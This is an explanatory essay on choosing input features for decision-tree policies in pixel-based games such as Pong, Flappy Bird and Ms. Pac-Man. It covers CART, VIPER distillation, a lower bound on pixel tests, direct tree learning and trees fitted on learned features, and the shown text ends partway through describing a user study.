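# Input features for decision-tree policies in pixel-based games

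## Background: policies, decision trees and what a game screen gives an agent

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. Programs that learn to play video games usually store their policy in a neural network, whose thousands or millions of weights nobody can read as a rule. A policy can also be a decision tree, a branching series of tests that each compare an input quantity with a threshold and eventually lead to an action. A person can follow a small tree on paper, and a program can check a larger one against a specification. This only helps if the person understands what the quantities represent, but a game screen supplies thousands of pixel brightnesses. Systems that play from the screen with a readable tree therefore use a feature extractor to turn each frame into the quantities that the tree tests.

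### Pong as a decision problem

Pong, for the Atari 2600 console, is a simplified table tennis game with two paddles and a ball. In the research version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent chooses among six joystick actions, which for most purposes amount to moving the paddle up, moving it down or leaving it still.

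Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the game advances, and the agent receives a reward. In Pong, the reward is 1 when the agent scores a point, −1 when the opponent does, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode, so an agent that wins 21–0 has a return of 21, the maximum. During training, researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying each by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, but the returns they report are usually undiscounted.

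The state is whatever determines how the game will continue, given the agent's actions, such as the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's speed and direction. The agent does not receive the state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first deep network to learn Atari games from the screen, and gave it the image and the reward but no access to the emulator's internals. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, researchers can also choose to get the console's entire working memory, which is only 128 bytes, instead of the image.

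The picture is much bigger. One frame has 210 rows of 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers between 0 and 255. To save computation, Mnih and colleagues converted the frame to grey and shrank it to 110 by 84. They then cut out an 84 by 84 square around the playing area because their graphics-card code required square inputs. The network received the last four processed frames stacked together, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

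Frames are stacked because a single frame of Pong shows the ball but not its direction, so two game states that call for opposite moves can look identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single frame as often not Markovian, meaning that it lacks information needed to predict what comes next. In Pong, the missing information is velocity, which a network can infer from four consecutive frames.

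*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses this 84 by 84 by 4 format, with each grey value computed as 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Its pipeline repeats each chosen action for four frames and takes the brighter value of each pixel over the last two, because some Atari objects flicker and would otherwise vanish from the input. These steps suit a neural network, but they produce a grid of brightness values in which no single entry represents an object such as the ball.

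### How a tree picks an action

Suppose the frames have already been converted into three named numbers: the ball's horizontal velocity (positive when it moves right, towards the agent), the ball's height, and the height of the centre of the agent's paddle. Heights are in pixels from the bottom of the screen. A tree with three tests can then express a sensible way to play, as in this hand-written example.

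```
ball_vx > 0 ?
  no  -> STAY
  yes -> ball_y - paddle_y > 4 ?
           yes -> UP
           no  -> ball_y - paddle_y < -4 ?
                    yes -> DOWN
                    no  -> STAY
```

The root, at the top of the tree, tests whether the ball is approaching. If it isn't, the paddle stays put. If it is, the second test checks whether the ball is more than four pixels above the paddle, in which case the paddle moves up. If not, the third test checks whether the ball is more than four pixels below the paddle, in which case the paddle moves down; otherwise it stays put. For example, if the ball is approaching at height 120 and the paddle is at 100, the ball is 20 pixels above the paddle, so the tree chooses UP at the second test and never reaches the third.

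Marton (2026) describes the general procedure in the same way in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. Each inner node tests the input and sends it to one of two children, and the leaf it reaches supplies the output. The tree divides the space of possible inputs into regions and assigns one action to each. A tree of depth d needs at most d tests per decision but can have up to 2^d leaves, which is 8 at depth 3 and 32,768 at depth 15.

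The first test in the Pong tree compares one feature with one threshold. This is called an axis-aligned split because its boundary is at right angles to that feature's axis. The other two tests are oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Here the weights are 1 for the height of the ball, −1 for the height of the paddle and 0 for everything else. As Marton explains, one oblique split can capture a relationship that would take many axis-aligned splits, but it gets hard to read when many weights differ from zero. A difference of two heights is easy to read, whereas a weighted sum of 28,224 pixels is in effect a small neural network. The same height test becomes axis-aligned if someone computes the difference beforehand and supplies it as a feature.

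Somebody or something has to find the tests, and the usual method is CART, short for classification and regression trees, which dates from 1984. It starts from a table of examples, each with feature values and a correct label. For a policy the label is an action. CART tries every feature with every useful threshold and keeps the pair that leaves the two resulting groups as unmixed as possible. It then repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule applies, such as a maximum depth. The common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. The score of a split, in the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual of a widely used software library, is

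G = (n_left / n) · H(left) + (n_right / n) · H(right)

where H is the impurity of a group and n counts examples. Lower is better.

An example table holds ten recorded Pong moments, five labelled UP and five labelled DOWN, so its impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the test "ball_y > 100" puts four UPs and one DOWN on one side, and one UP and four DOWNs on the other, each side has impurity 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, and the split reduces impurity by 0.18. If the table also has a column for the height difference, and that column separates the two labels perfectly, splitting on it reduces the impurity to zero, so CART chooses that split. Without the column, CART cannot make this split, because it searches thoroughly but only among the features it receives.

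It is also greedy, taking the best split at each step and never revising it. In Marton's example of 20 Titanic passengers, plain CART reaches 85% accuracy, while a version that looks one step further ahead reaches 90%. Most people still use the greedy method because looking ahead takes a lot of computation and finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method does it quickly for large problems.

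### Two ways to obtain a tree policy

CART needs a correct label for every example, but a game provides a score instead, often long after the action that earned it. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

Direct learning trains the tree from reward, with no teacher. Neural networks learn by small adjustments along a gradient, but a threshold test jumps from one branch to the other and offers no gradient to follow. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients and grows the tree only when a new split would raise the expected return by enough. Other methods train a soft tree, in which every input travels down all branches with different weights, and harden it afterwards. Hardening can lower the return sharply. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports an average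 drop from 500 to 128 on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The method it ​introduces, SYMPOL, keeps the hard tests while the agent plays and treats them as smooth only when computing the update. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes and balanced the pole perfectly, but on a simulated moon landing they scored −57 where a neural network scored 241. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses integer programming to search for the best tree outright, but its formulation needs a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

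Distillation starts from a neural network that already plays well, the teacher, and trains a tree to imitate it. Now there are labels, because the teacher can supply an action for any situation, and CART can do the rest. The simplest version records the teacher's games and fits a tree to them. Its weakness shows at the tree's first mistake, which leads to positions that the teacher would never have got into and that the training table therefore lacks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with VIPER, the algorithm that most later work on distilled trees either uses or argues with. It runs in a loop:

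1. Let the current tree play some games and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher plays.
2. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states, and add the answers to all the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking states more often the more a mistake there would cost.
4. Fit a new tree to that set with CART, and go back to the first step.

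After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. The third step weights each state by V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the return that the teacher expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and the teacher then takes over. The difference is how much return the agent loses by making the worst available move. When the ball has just left the agent's paddle, the choice of move barely matters, and the weight might be 0.02. When the ball is about to arrive, a wrong move loses the point and the weight might be 1, so this state appears fifty times as often in the training set. When the ball is already out of reach, the weight is close to zero because no action can save the point.

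The weighting produces smaller trees. On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues matched the teacher's perfect return of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while the same loop without the weights needed 7,967. For a return of 20, the trees had 127 nodes with the weights and 3,459 without. Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the imitator's return can fall short of the teacher's, and use the tree's structure to verify a controller for a simplified Pong.

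Distillation does not always work this well. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares teachers with their trees on ten control tasks. Both score 355 on a swimming robot, but on a running robot the teacher scores 8,898 and the tree 5,023. Xiong and colleagues give a reason to expect such gaps. A small tree may use its few tests to copy details of the teacher's play that earn no reward, instead of learning a simpler strategy that it could represent in full. This favors learning the tree directly where that is feasible, though a strong teacher is often easier to get than a good tree.

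Whichever route is chosen, the tree's inputs still have to be decided. The control tasks in these comparisons come with short lists of physical quantities, such as the position and speed of a cart. In VIPER's Pong experiment, the teacher took the screen as its input, while the tree received the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the paddle. (The paper calls this seven dimensions, though it lists eight quantities.) Bastani and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that these numbers come from the raw images, and defend working from them as a reasonable limitation for safety-critical systems. It may well be reasonable for their purpose, which is verification. But for anyone who wants a readable agent that plays from the screen, getting these numbers from the images is a large part of the problem.

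### What makes a tree readable

People often call decision trees interpretable without defining the term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates several meanings, two of which matter most here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, including each input, has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that selects patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

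A tree can have either property without the other. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils controllers into trees with about 1,800 tests each at depth 15, over 50 features. The most common tests concern the distance to the nearest target, so a reader can understand many nodes individually. Following a single decision is tedious but possible, since it takes at most 15 tests, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf, so there are two kinds of simulatability, and he denies that deep trees are intrinsically interpretable. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) caps its trees at depth 6 for this reason, which still allows 63 tests.

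A tree might have three tests on pixels, the first of which is "row 41, column 70 of the newest frame is brighter than 120". Anyone can simulate it in seconds, but the bright pixel could belong to the ball, a paddle or the score, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Lipton's second notion excludes such a tree, since it "requires that inputs themselves be individually interpretable". *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly defines interpretability as requiring both a transparent model and the avoidance of complex input variables. Most readers would probably prefer a somewhat larger tree on ball and paddle positions to a small tree on pixels.

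Good names are not enough, though. Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly, and notes that a model can link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its other inputs include signs of old age. In a game, a more basic worry is that the numbers behind the names may be wrong. The test "ball_y − paddle_y > 4" is readable because of the names in it, but their values come from a feature extractor, which is usually a neural network. It may have learned to find objects, or to predict quantities that people chose in advance (a concept bottleneck). If it reports the height of the wrong white square as ball_y, the tree looks just as sensible but sends the paddle to the wrong place. For any tree that plays from a screen, we therefore need to establish which inputs make it both competent and readable, and who or what verifies that those inputs match their names.

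## Why a small decision tree cannot play from raw pixels

CART works on any table of numbers, so a programmer can fit a tree directly to pixel brightnesses and skip the feature extractor. The resulting tree is usually either very large or often wrong. A short argument proves this for a simplified screen and shows why it happens.

### A lower bound on the number of pixel tests

In a simple example, a ball covers exactly one pixel of a black screen with N pixels. The tree must output "upper" if the ball is in the upper half of the screen and "lower" otherwise. Each test compares one pixel with a threshold, so here it checks whether that pixel is lit.

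The path through the tree on which every answer is "not lit" tests some number m of different pixels. If the ball is at a position that this path does not test, every tested pixel is dark, so the frame reaches the leaf at the end of the path. That leaf has a single label, "upper" or "lower", so the tree is wrong for every untested position in the other half. A tree that makes no mistakes must therefore test all N/2 positions in that half along this path, so m is at least N/2.

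An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so the path needs at least 3,528 tests. This bound is tight, because a tree can check the pixels of the upper half one by one and output "lower" if none is lit, which takes exactly 3,528 tests when the ball is in the lower half. If the ball's height is a feature, one test is enough. An oblique split could also do it in one test by summing the brightness of the upper half, but that test would have 3,528 nonzero weights.

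A bigger ball makes the task easier. If the ball covers k pixels, it covers any given pixel in at most k of its positions, so one test rules out at most k positions instead of one. The bound drops to N/(2k), where N is now the number of positions the ball can take. A 2×2-pixel ball still requires more than 850 tests. Large objects are much less of a problem, but in many games the most important object is the smallest one on the screen.

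The bound applies to trees that are right for every position. Allowing some errors does not help much by itself. If all positions are equally likely and the tree may be wrong for a share δ of them, it still needs (1/2 − δ)N/k tests, which for a one-pixel ball and 10% errors comes to 2,823. A tree can save many more tests when some positions are more likely or more important than others. For example, it could ignore the ball until it crosses one column in front of the paddle, and would then need only the 84 pixels of that column (provided the ball doesn't jump over the column between frames). Errors in states that the agent never visits don't affect its play. So the bound doesn't rule out a passable pixel tree of moderate size for a particular game. But such a tree relies on objects appearing in their usual places and is likely to fail when they appear elsewhere.

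### Finding the tests from examples

The bound applies to the best possible pixel tree. CART also has to find its tests one at a time from recorded frames, which is harder with pixels than with coordinates.

Suppose the one-pixel ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a frame of N pixels. Before any split, half the frames are "upper" and half are "lower", so the Gini impurity is 0.5. A test on one pixel separates the 1 frame in N where that pixel is lit and leaves the rest almost as mixed as before. This reduces the impurity by 1/(2(N − 1)), or about 0.00007 for an 84 by 84 frame, whereas a split on the ball's height removes the full 0.5. Every pixel gives the same tiny gain, so the greedy search has no basis for choosing between them. In a real recording the gains differ slightly by chance, and CART might well choose a pixel of the score display that happened to correlate with one of the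 actions. If the stopping rule requires a minimum gain, CART may not split at all.

The tree also needs many training frames. In 10,000 such frames, each pixel is lit 1.4 times on average, and about a quarter of the positions never occur. Testing a pixel that was never lit in training doesn't improve a split, so CART leaves all the missing positions in the "not lit" leaf. The tree mislabels those in the wrong half, about 12% of all positions, even though it has thousands of tests. With height as a feature, a hundred frames are enough to place the threshold within a row or two of the correct one.

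To play Pong, a decision tree must compare the positions of the ball and the paddle. When a pixel test detects the ball, the tree still has to find the paddle, and it has only one or two frames in that branch to learn from. *A Cautionary Tale on Fitting Decision Trees to Data from Additive Models* explains that trees average responses only within each leaf, so they are less able to detect structure that runs through the whole data set. The rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" is an example. A pixel tree has to relearn it for every ball position, because each position has its own branch and examples in one branch don't affect another. Neural networks have less of this problem because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, updating a network's parameters on a single transition can change its predictions for many inputs.

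An early experiment shows that learning from pixels depends heavily on whether nearby positions look alike. In *Reinforcement learning with raw image pixels as input state*, Ernst, Marée and Wehenkel (2006) placed an agent on a square of 101 by 101 positions, with rewards in two of its corners. The agent received a 30 by 30 window of a grey patterned image, centred on its position, instead of its coordinates. The learning algorithm estimated the return of each of four actions with an ensemble of 50 fully grown trees. With 10,000 samples the agent came close to the best possible score, though it learned more slowly than with coordinates, for which 2,000 samples were nearly enough.

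The image consisted of square tiles in random shades of grey, and Ernst and colleagues varied the size of the tiles. When each tile was a single pixel, the images at two neighbouring positions had no more pixels in common than those at two distant ones, and the score was poor. They explain that for most new positions the trees could then predict little more than the average of the training set. Larger tiles improved the score up to a point, after which too many positions looked the same. Trees can therefore learn from pixels under favourable conditions, but this took 200 fully grown trees, which nobody could read, and a picture in which a step in any direction changes many pixels at once. An image of a small ball on a black background is closer to the single-pixel tiles, on which the trees scored poorly.

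Even a correct pixel tree would be hard to interpret, because a reader would have to notice that the 3,528 pixels it tests make up the upper half of the screen.

### A tree on the pixels of Flappy Bird

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), Liu, Schulte and colleagues fitted trees to the pixels of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. They shrank each frame to 80 by 80 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and stacked four frames. Each test in the tree therefore checks whether a pixel is lit or dark, as in the proof. The game suits such tests fairly well because the pipes are large and the bird moves only up and down.

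The teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action. Liu and colleagues' method, the linear model U-tree (LMUT), copies these estimates. It splits on single pixels, but each leaf contains a linear model (a weighted sum of all the inputs) instead of one fixed value. They trained it in two ways, on a record of the teacher's training and on new games played by the finished teacher. They compared it with CART, two versions of an older method called M5, and a continuous U-tree (CUT), which learns from reward without a teacher.

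| Model | Trained on | Average return | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (teacher) | reward | 123.42 | – |
| LMUT | games by the finished teacher | 103.32 | 229 |
| LMUT | record of the teacher's training | 97.62 | 579 |
| CART | record of the teacher's training | 79.13 | 700 |
| CUT | reward | 78.51 | – |
| M5, linear leaves | record of the teacher's training | 78.26 | 413 |
| M5, constant leaves | record of the teacher's training | 42.14 | 226 |

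Trees with a few hundred leaves can evidently play this game to some extent, as expected if they only have to handle the states that occur in play. But the best of them relies heavily on the linear models in its 229 leaves. Each model has a weight for each of at least 6,400 pixels, so most of the tree consists of about 1.5 million weights that nobody could read.

The returns do not show how much of the tree's lost return is due to pixels. CART kept 64% of the teacher's return on Flappy Bird but only 57% on Cart Pole, where it had four inputs. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the training record, which includes many bad moves the teacher made early in its training. The M5 tree with linear leaves matched the teacher's estimates most closely but played much worse than LMUT.

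The pixels made the computation harder. Only 20,000 transitions of Flappy Bird fit in 32 gigabytes of memory, and another tree learner in the comparison needed 29 minutes to process ten transitions, so Liu and colleagues left that learner out for this game. The explanations were also less informative. Liu and colleagues could extract rules about the angle and speed of the pole for Cart Pole, but for Flappy Bird they marked the most influential pixels on the screen and observed that many lie where the bird usually is. This suggests that the bird's position matters, but it doesn't show when the tree makes the bird flap.

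### What the distillation bound implies about inputs

The theory behind VIPER leads to a similar conclusion without any reference to pixels. Bastani and colleagues first analyse a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger, which weights mistakes as VIPER does but is not limited to trees. They prove that after enough rounds, with high probability, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(tree) ≤ J(teacher) + T · ε + a lower-order term

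J is a policy's return with the sign reversed, and T is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. ε is the average loss per step of the best policy in the permitted class, measured on the states from training. Loss here means disagreement with the teacher, weighted by how much return the disagreement could lose. In a game of 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.01 allows the tree to fall 10 points short of the teacher.

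The input features help define the permitted class of policies, which for a tree might be "all trees of depth 10 with tests on these features". If no tree of that depth can reproduce the teacher's actions, because the features lack the necessary information or spread it over thousands of pixels, then ε is large and more training rounds will not reduce it. A better teacher lowers J(teacher) but not ε, and may raise ε if it plays better by reacting to details that the tree cannot detect.

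Bastani and colleagues also prove that the tree's shortfall exactly equals T times the average return that its choices give up per step, in the states that the tree itself visits. This equation matters because an upper bound alone doesn't prove that a tree with poor inputs plays badly. No teacher or training method can produce a tree with a higher return than the best tree in the class without changing the inputs or the permitted size.

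The weighting improves the theoretical bound. In games where a single mistake forfeits everything that follows, the bound can grow with T² without the weighting, but it grows linearly with the weighting if the imitator is accurate in the states where such mistakes can happen. This guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER because the proof requires a convex loss, which roughly means one without misleading local optima, and the loss of a decision tree is not convex. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe their use of CART as a heuristic. CART may not find a good tree even if one exists in the class, which is a serious concern with pixel inputs because each single split gains almost nothing.

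### A teacher on pixels and a tree on features

Neural networks do well with pixels, so the obvious remedy is to keep giving the teacher pixels and give the tree a short list of features, as Bastani and colleagues did for Atari Pong. This works only to the extent that the features contain the information the teacher's decisions depend on.

Suppose the tree receives the heights of the ball and the paddle but not the ball's direction. In 100 recorded frames with the same two heights, the ball is ten pixels above the paddle. The ball is approaching in 55 of them, and the teacher moves up. In the other 45 it is moving away, and the teacher stays put. The teacher is consistent, but the tree's training data contains identical rows with different labels. The tree's best choice is UP, which disagrees with the teacher in 45 of the 100 frames. In general, among frames with identical features, the tree's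 rate of disagreement is at least 1 minus the share of the teacher's most common action.

Whatever the features leave out therefore becomes label noise for the tree, and collecting more games does not remove it. If the table has other columns, CART may fit the noise by splitting on chance patterns in them, which makes the tree bigger without making it better. The harm depends on the game. It is small in the example, because moving the paddle while the ball flies away rarely loses a point. Leaving out the ball's vertical speed could do more harm, since it determines where the ball will arrive.

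One of the Pong features is the jerk of the agent's paddle, the rate at which its acceleration changes. Calculating jerk takes four successive positions, which a teacher with four stacked frames has. The feature list leaves out the opponent's paddle, although the teacher's input shows it. The largest tree still reached a perfect 21, so the omission evidently didn't lower its score. That wasn't certain beforehand, and a similar omission might matter in another game.

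The mismatch disappears if the teacher learns from the same features as the tree. Bastani and colleagues did this in a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. A tree of 31 nodes kept the ball in play for all 250 steps of every test game. They then used a solver to look for starting states from which the tree would lose, and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. After they added one node at the top of the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

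Such a proof requires a model of how the inputs change from one step to the next. For five coordinates, that model takes a few lines of mechanics, but for thousands of pixels it would be much harder to write down. If the teacher and the tree are both trained on features, the teacher also loses the information the features omit. Its labels become consistent, but it plays worse if that information was needed to play well.

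### Learning the tree from reward

A tree that learns directly from reward uses no labels, so it avoids label noise. But the training method does not change the highest return that a tree of a given size can reach on given inputs. In the Flappy Bird comparison, the tree that learned from reward scored 78.51 and the CART imitation tree scored 79.13. These close scores are only weak evidence of a common limit, because they come from one game and one old algorithm for learning from reward. On Cart Pole, the tree that learned from reward scored 20.93 and the imitation tree scored 100.52, which suggests that learning from reward has difficulties of its own.

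*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues) recasts building a decision tree as a problem that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve. At the start of each decision, the agent observes only the range within which each feature can lie. It can either take a real action, such as moving the paddle, or make a test, such as "is ball_y at most 100?". A test narrows the range of that feature and incurs a small penalty. After a real action, the ranges return to their full width. If the agent's choices depend only on the ranges, its policy is a decision tree, with the tests as inner nodes and the real actions as leaves.

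Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, showed that learning a decision-tree policy by reinforcement learning is a partially observable problem, meaning the agent must act without knowing the full state. This restriction is deliberate, because an agent that already knew the feature values would have no reason to test them. The agent also cannot remember earlier decisions or choose at random, because then its behaviour would not be a fixed tree. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even if the game's rules are fully known. Standard learning methods struggle too, because the value of knowing, say, only that the ball is in the upper half depends on which states the rest of the policy leads to, so changing one part of the tree alters the value of the others.

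The experiment used a four-cell grid, where the best tree has a single test: go right if x is at most 1, otherwise go down. Across many settings, with up to a million training steps per run, Q-learning (a standard algorithm) found this tree 3% of the time. The failed runs often ended with a tree that always takes the same action. When Q-learning had access to the full state and did not have to produce a tree, it found the best policy 50% of the time. On a related task where partial observability plays no role, the same kind of algorithm consistently found the best tree, which supports the explanation.

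Using pixels as features would make this problem much larger. In Topin and colleagues' formulation, n features with p possible thresholds each add n × p test actions. With three thresholds each, seven Pong features add 21 test actions, while the 28,224 pixel values of a stacked frame add 84,672, nearly all of which are useless in any given frame.

Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on imitation, or on trees whose shape is fixed in advance. But they show on the same grid that imitation can also go wrong. Several actions are equally good in the goal cell, and a teacher that goes left there uses three actions overall. A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it can't copy this teacher exactly, and VIPER often missed the best tree as a result. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree.

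SYMPOL, the method that keeps hard tests while the agent plays, belongs to the fixed-shape family. Marton and colleagues found it hard to keep training stable, because changing a test near the top of the tree can send many states down different paths. To address this, they collected more and more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. SYMPOL also stores a selection weight and a threshold for every input at every inner node. At the depth of 7 that they used, this is 1,016 numbers for CartPole's four inputs, but it would be about 7.2 million for stacked Atari frames. Learning which few of those numbers matter would probably be difficult, even though a computer can easily store them all.

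Marton and colleagues did not test SYMPOL on pixels. They used control tasks and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent receives the type of object in each nearby cell. SYMPOL did well on MiniGrid, scoring 0.953 on a task with a gap in a field of lava, where a neural network scored 0.760. The researchers attribute the good results on grids to the tree testing one feature at a time, which suits categorical features, and caution that the method may be less suitable for physical relationships, which Pong depends on.

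A MiniGrid observation is laid out like a picture, but it has few cells and each has a meaning. A tree can test whether there is lava directly in front of the agent, and because the view moves with the agent, that test applies wherever the agent stands. In one task, Marton and colleagues saw from such tests that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava instead of looking for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

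## Trees on a few learned features that have no names

A tree policy needs inputs that are few and meaningful to a reader. Hand-picked features, such as the height of the ball, satisfy both requirements. A neural network can satisfy the first by compressing a frame into a handful of numbers, so the tree does not need thousands of pixel tests. But compression does not ensure that each number stands for one thing in the game.

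Suppose a network compresses the heights of the ball and the paddle in Pong into these two numbers:

a = 0.6 · ball_y + 0.8 · paddle_y

b = 0.8 · ball_y − 0.6 · paddle_y

Together, a and b keep all the information about the two heights, since ball_y = 0.6a + 0.8b and paddle_y = 0.8a − 0.6b. With the ball at 100 and the paddle at 50, a is 100. With the ball at 20 and the paddle at 110, a is also 100, although the paddle should go up in the first case and down in the second. Even a reader who knows the formula therefore can't match a test such as "a > 90" to anything a player would recognise. A neural network can undo the mixture in its next layer and play just as well as with the heights, so training on reward does not favour the heights. An axis-aligned tree can't undo the mixture, so it has to approximate "the ball is above the paddle", which becomes b > a/7, with a staircase of tests on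 a and b separately.

### How few numbers are enough

The decision-making part of an Atari agent can be very small. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) separates it from the image processing. A compressor builds a dictionary of pictures as the agent plays. To encode a frame, it finds the most similar picture in the dictionary, subtracts it, and repeats this with whatever is left. The code is a string of ones and zeros that records which pictures it used. If too much of a training frame is left, the remainder becomes a new dictionary picture. Most dictionaries ended up with 30 to 50 pictures, though some games with many small moving parts needed over 100.

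The policy is a single layer of 6 to 18 neurons, one per action. It has about 3,000 connections, while the networks that Cuccu and colleagues compared it with have at least 436,000. Its scores were mixed. It beat a larger evolved network on Phoenix, 4,600 to 4,041, but lost to it on Kangaroo, 1,200 to 11,200. Training took two to three hours on one machine, so more computation might have helped. Cuccu and colleagues argue that their compressor is too simple to contribute to the decisions, and that the policies must therefore be simple. These policies are not trees, since every neuron takes the whole code as input, but the dictionary pictures can be inspected. In Qbert, one shows the background and others show lit cubes, the player's figure and enemies.

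Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found agents that relied on even fewer numbers. He left a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) at its random starting weights and trained only the layers after it, the first of which had 64 neurons. In Pong, agents used 1 to 3 of the 64 when the game was fully predictable and 5 to 11 when the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. Three of the latter agents, with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons, had returns of 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. Silencing those neurons dropped each agent's return to −21, the worst possible result. Agents used 17 to 26 neurons in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. When Norton trained the convolutional network too, Pong agents used nearly all 64, so ordinary training does not by itself limit agents to a few neurons.

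None of these neurons has a name, because each is a weighted sum of 3,136 random features. For one Pong agent with three active neurons, Norton could sort them into neurons that separate the actions and neurons that encode the expected return. But those descriptions concern the agent's decision rather than the screen, so someone reading a tree with the test "expected return is above 0.4" would not know what on the screen had raised the return.

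### ReShap: sixteen numbers for Ms. Pac-Man

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted trees to a compression of this kind. The first part of the teacher's own network, a convolutional network, turns four stacked frames into 16 numbers, F1 to F16. The tree therefore has the same information as the layers that choose the teacher's action, so missing information does not cause label noise. Qian and colleagues ran each teacher for 1,000 episodes, recorded the 16 numbers and the action at every step, and fitted a tree to the whole record.

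ReShap also computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the features. A feature's value is the average change in the output when it is added to a group of other features, taken over all possible groups. Qian and colleagues use these values to rank the features, not to build the tree. A high value shows that F13 matters to the teacher, but it doesn't show what F13 represents.

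The teachers were trained with DQN, PPO and A2C on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner and on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. The table gives returns as percentages of the teacher's return. Logistic regression, the comparison model, computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

| Game | Teacher | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
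| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 |

The table omits the A2C teachers on the two Atari games because each took a single action throughout. As Qian and colleagues point out, their trees have only one leaf and match them trivially. The percentages don't show how well a teacher played. The PPO teacher in Ms. Pac-Man used only four of its nine actions in the recorded games, which probably made it easier to imitate.

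Only LunarLander has named features here, which are physical quantities such as velocity and angle. Yet its trees lost 18% to 54% of the teacher's return, while the trees on unnamed Atari features lost almost nothing. This is probably because training shaped the Atari features to make the teacher's action easy to compute, whereas the lander's physical quantities still need to be combined. If so, a tree's high return on learned features partly reflects how much of the computation the feature extractor has already done.

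Qian and colleagues trace one decision through each PPO tree:

| Step | Ms. Pac-Man | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F13 is 6.81, above 0.81 | vertical velocity is −0.580, below −0.05 |
| 2 | F7 is 0.00, below 1.97 | angular velocity is −0.050, below 0.02 |
| 3 | F11 is 11.71, below 20.08 | vertical velocity is −0.580, below −0.1 |
| Action | 7 | fire the main engine |

Both paths take three comparisons and are equally easy to follow. The LunarLander path also makes sense, because the craft is falling and hardly turning, so it fires the engine to slow down. A reader can also criticize the path, for example because it never tests the altitude and so brakes the same way at any height. A reader can't judge the Ms. Pac-Man path like this, since F13 could concern a ghost, a pellet or a wall. When Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain this path in terms of the game, it only repeated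 that F13 was above its threshold and that F7 and F11 were below theirs.

They acknowledge the problem among their limitations: "The extracted state features lack explicit semantic meanings." They plan to derive meaningful features with vision-language models.

Qian and colleagues also pruned the trees they display to depth three, but the returns come from the full trees. The pruning hardly matters for the Ms. Pac-Man path above, because the teacher chose action 7 in 75,899 of the 76,141 recorded states that reach its last node. On branches where the teacher's choices vary more, the full tree may apply many more tests and choose other actions.

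### What the study of 50 people measured

Qian and colleagues also gave 50 participants Ms. Pac-Man states and the PPO tree, and asked them to work out which action the tree would choose. They recorded the participants' accuracy, response times and, after four questions, trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5.

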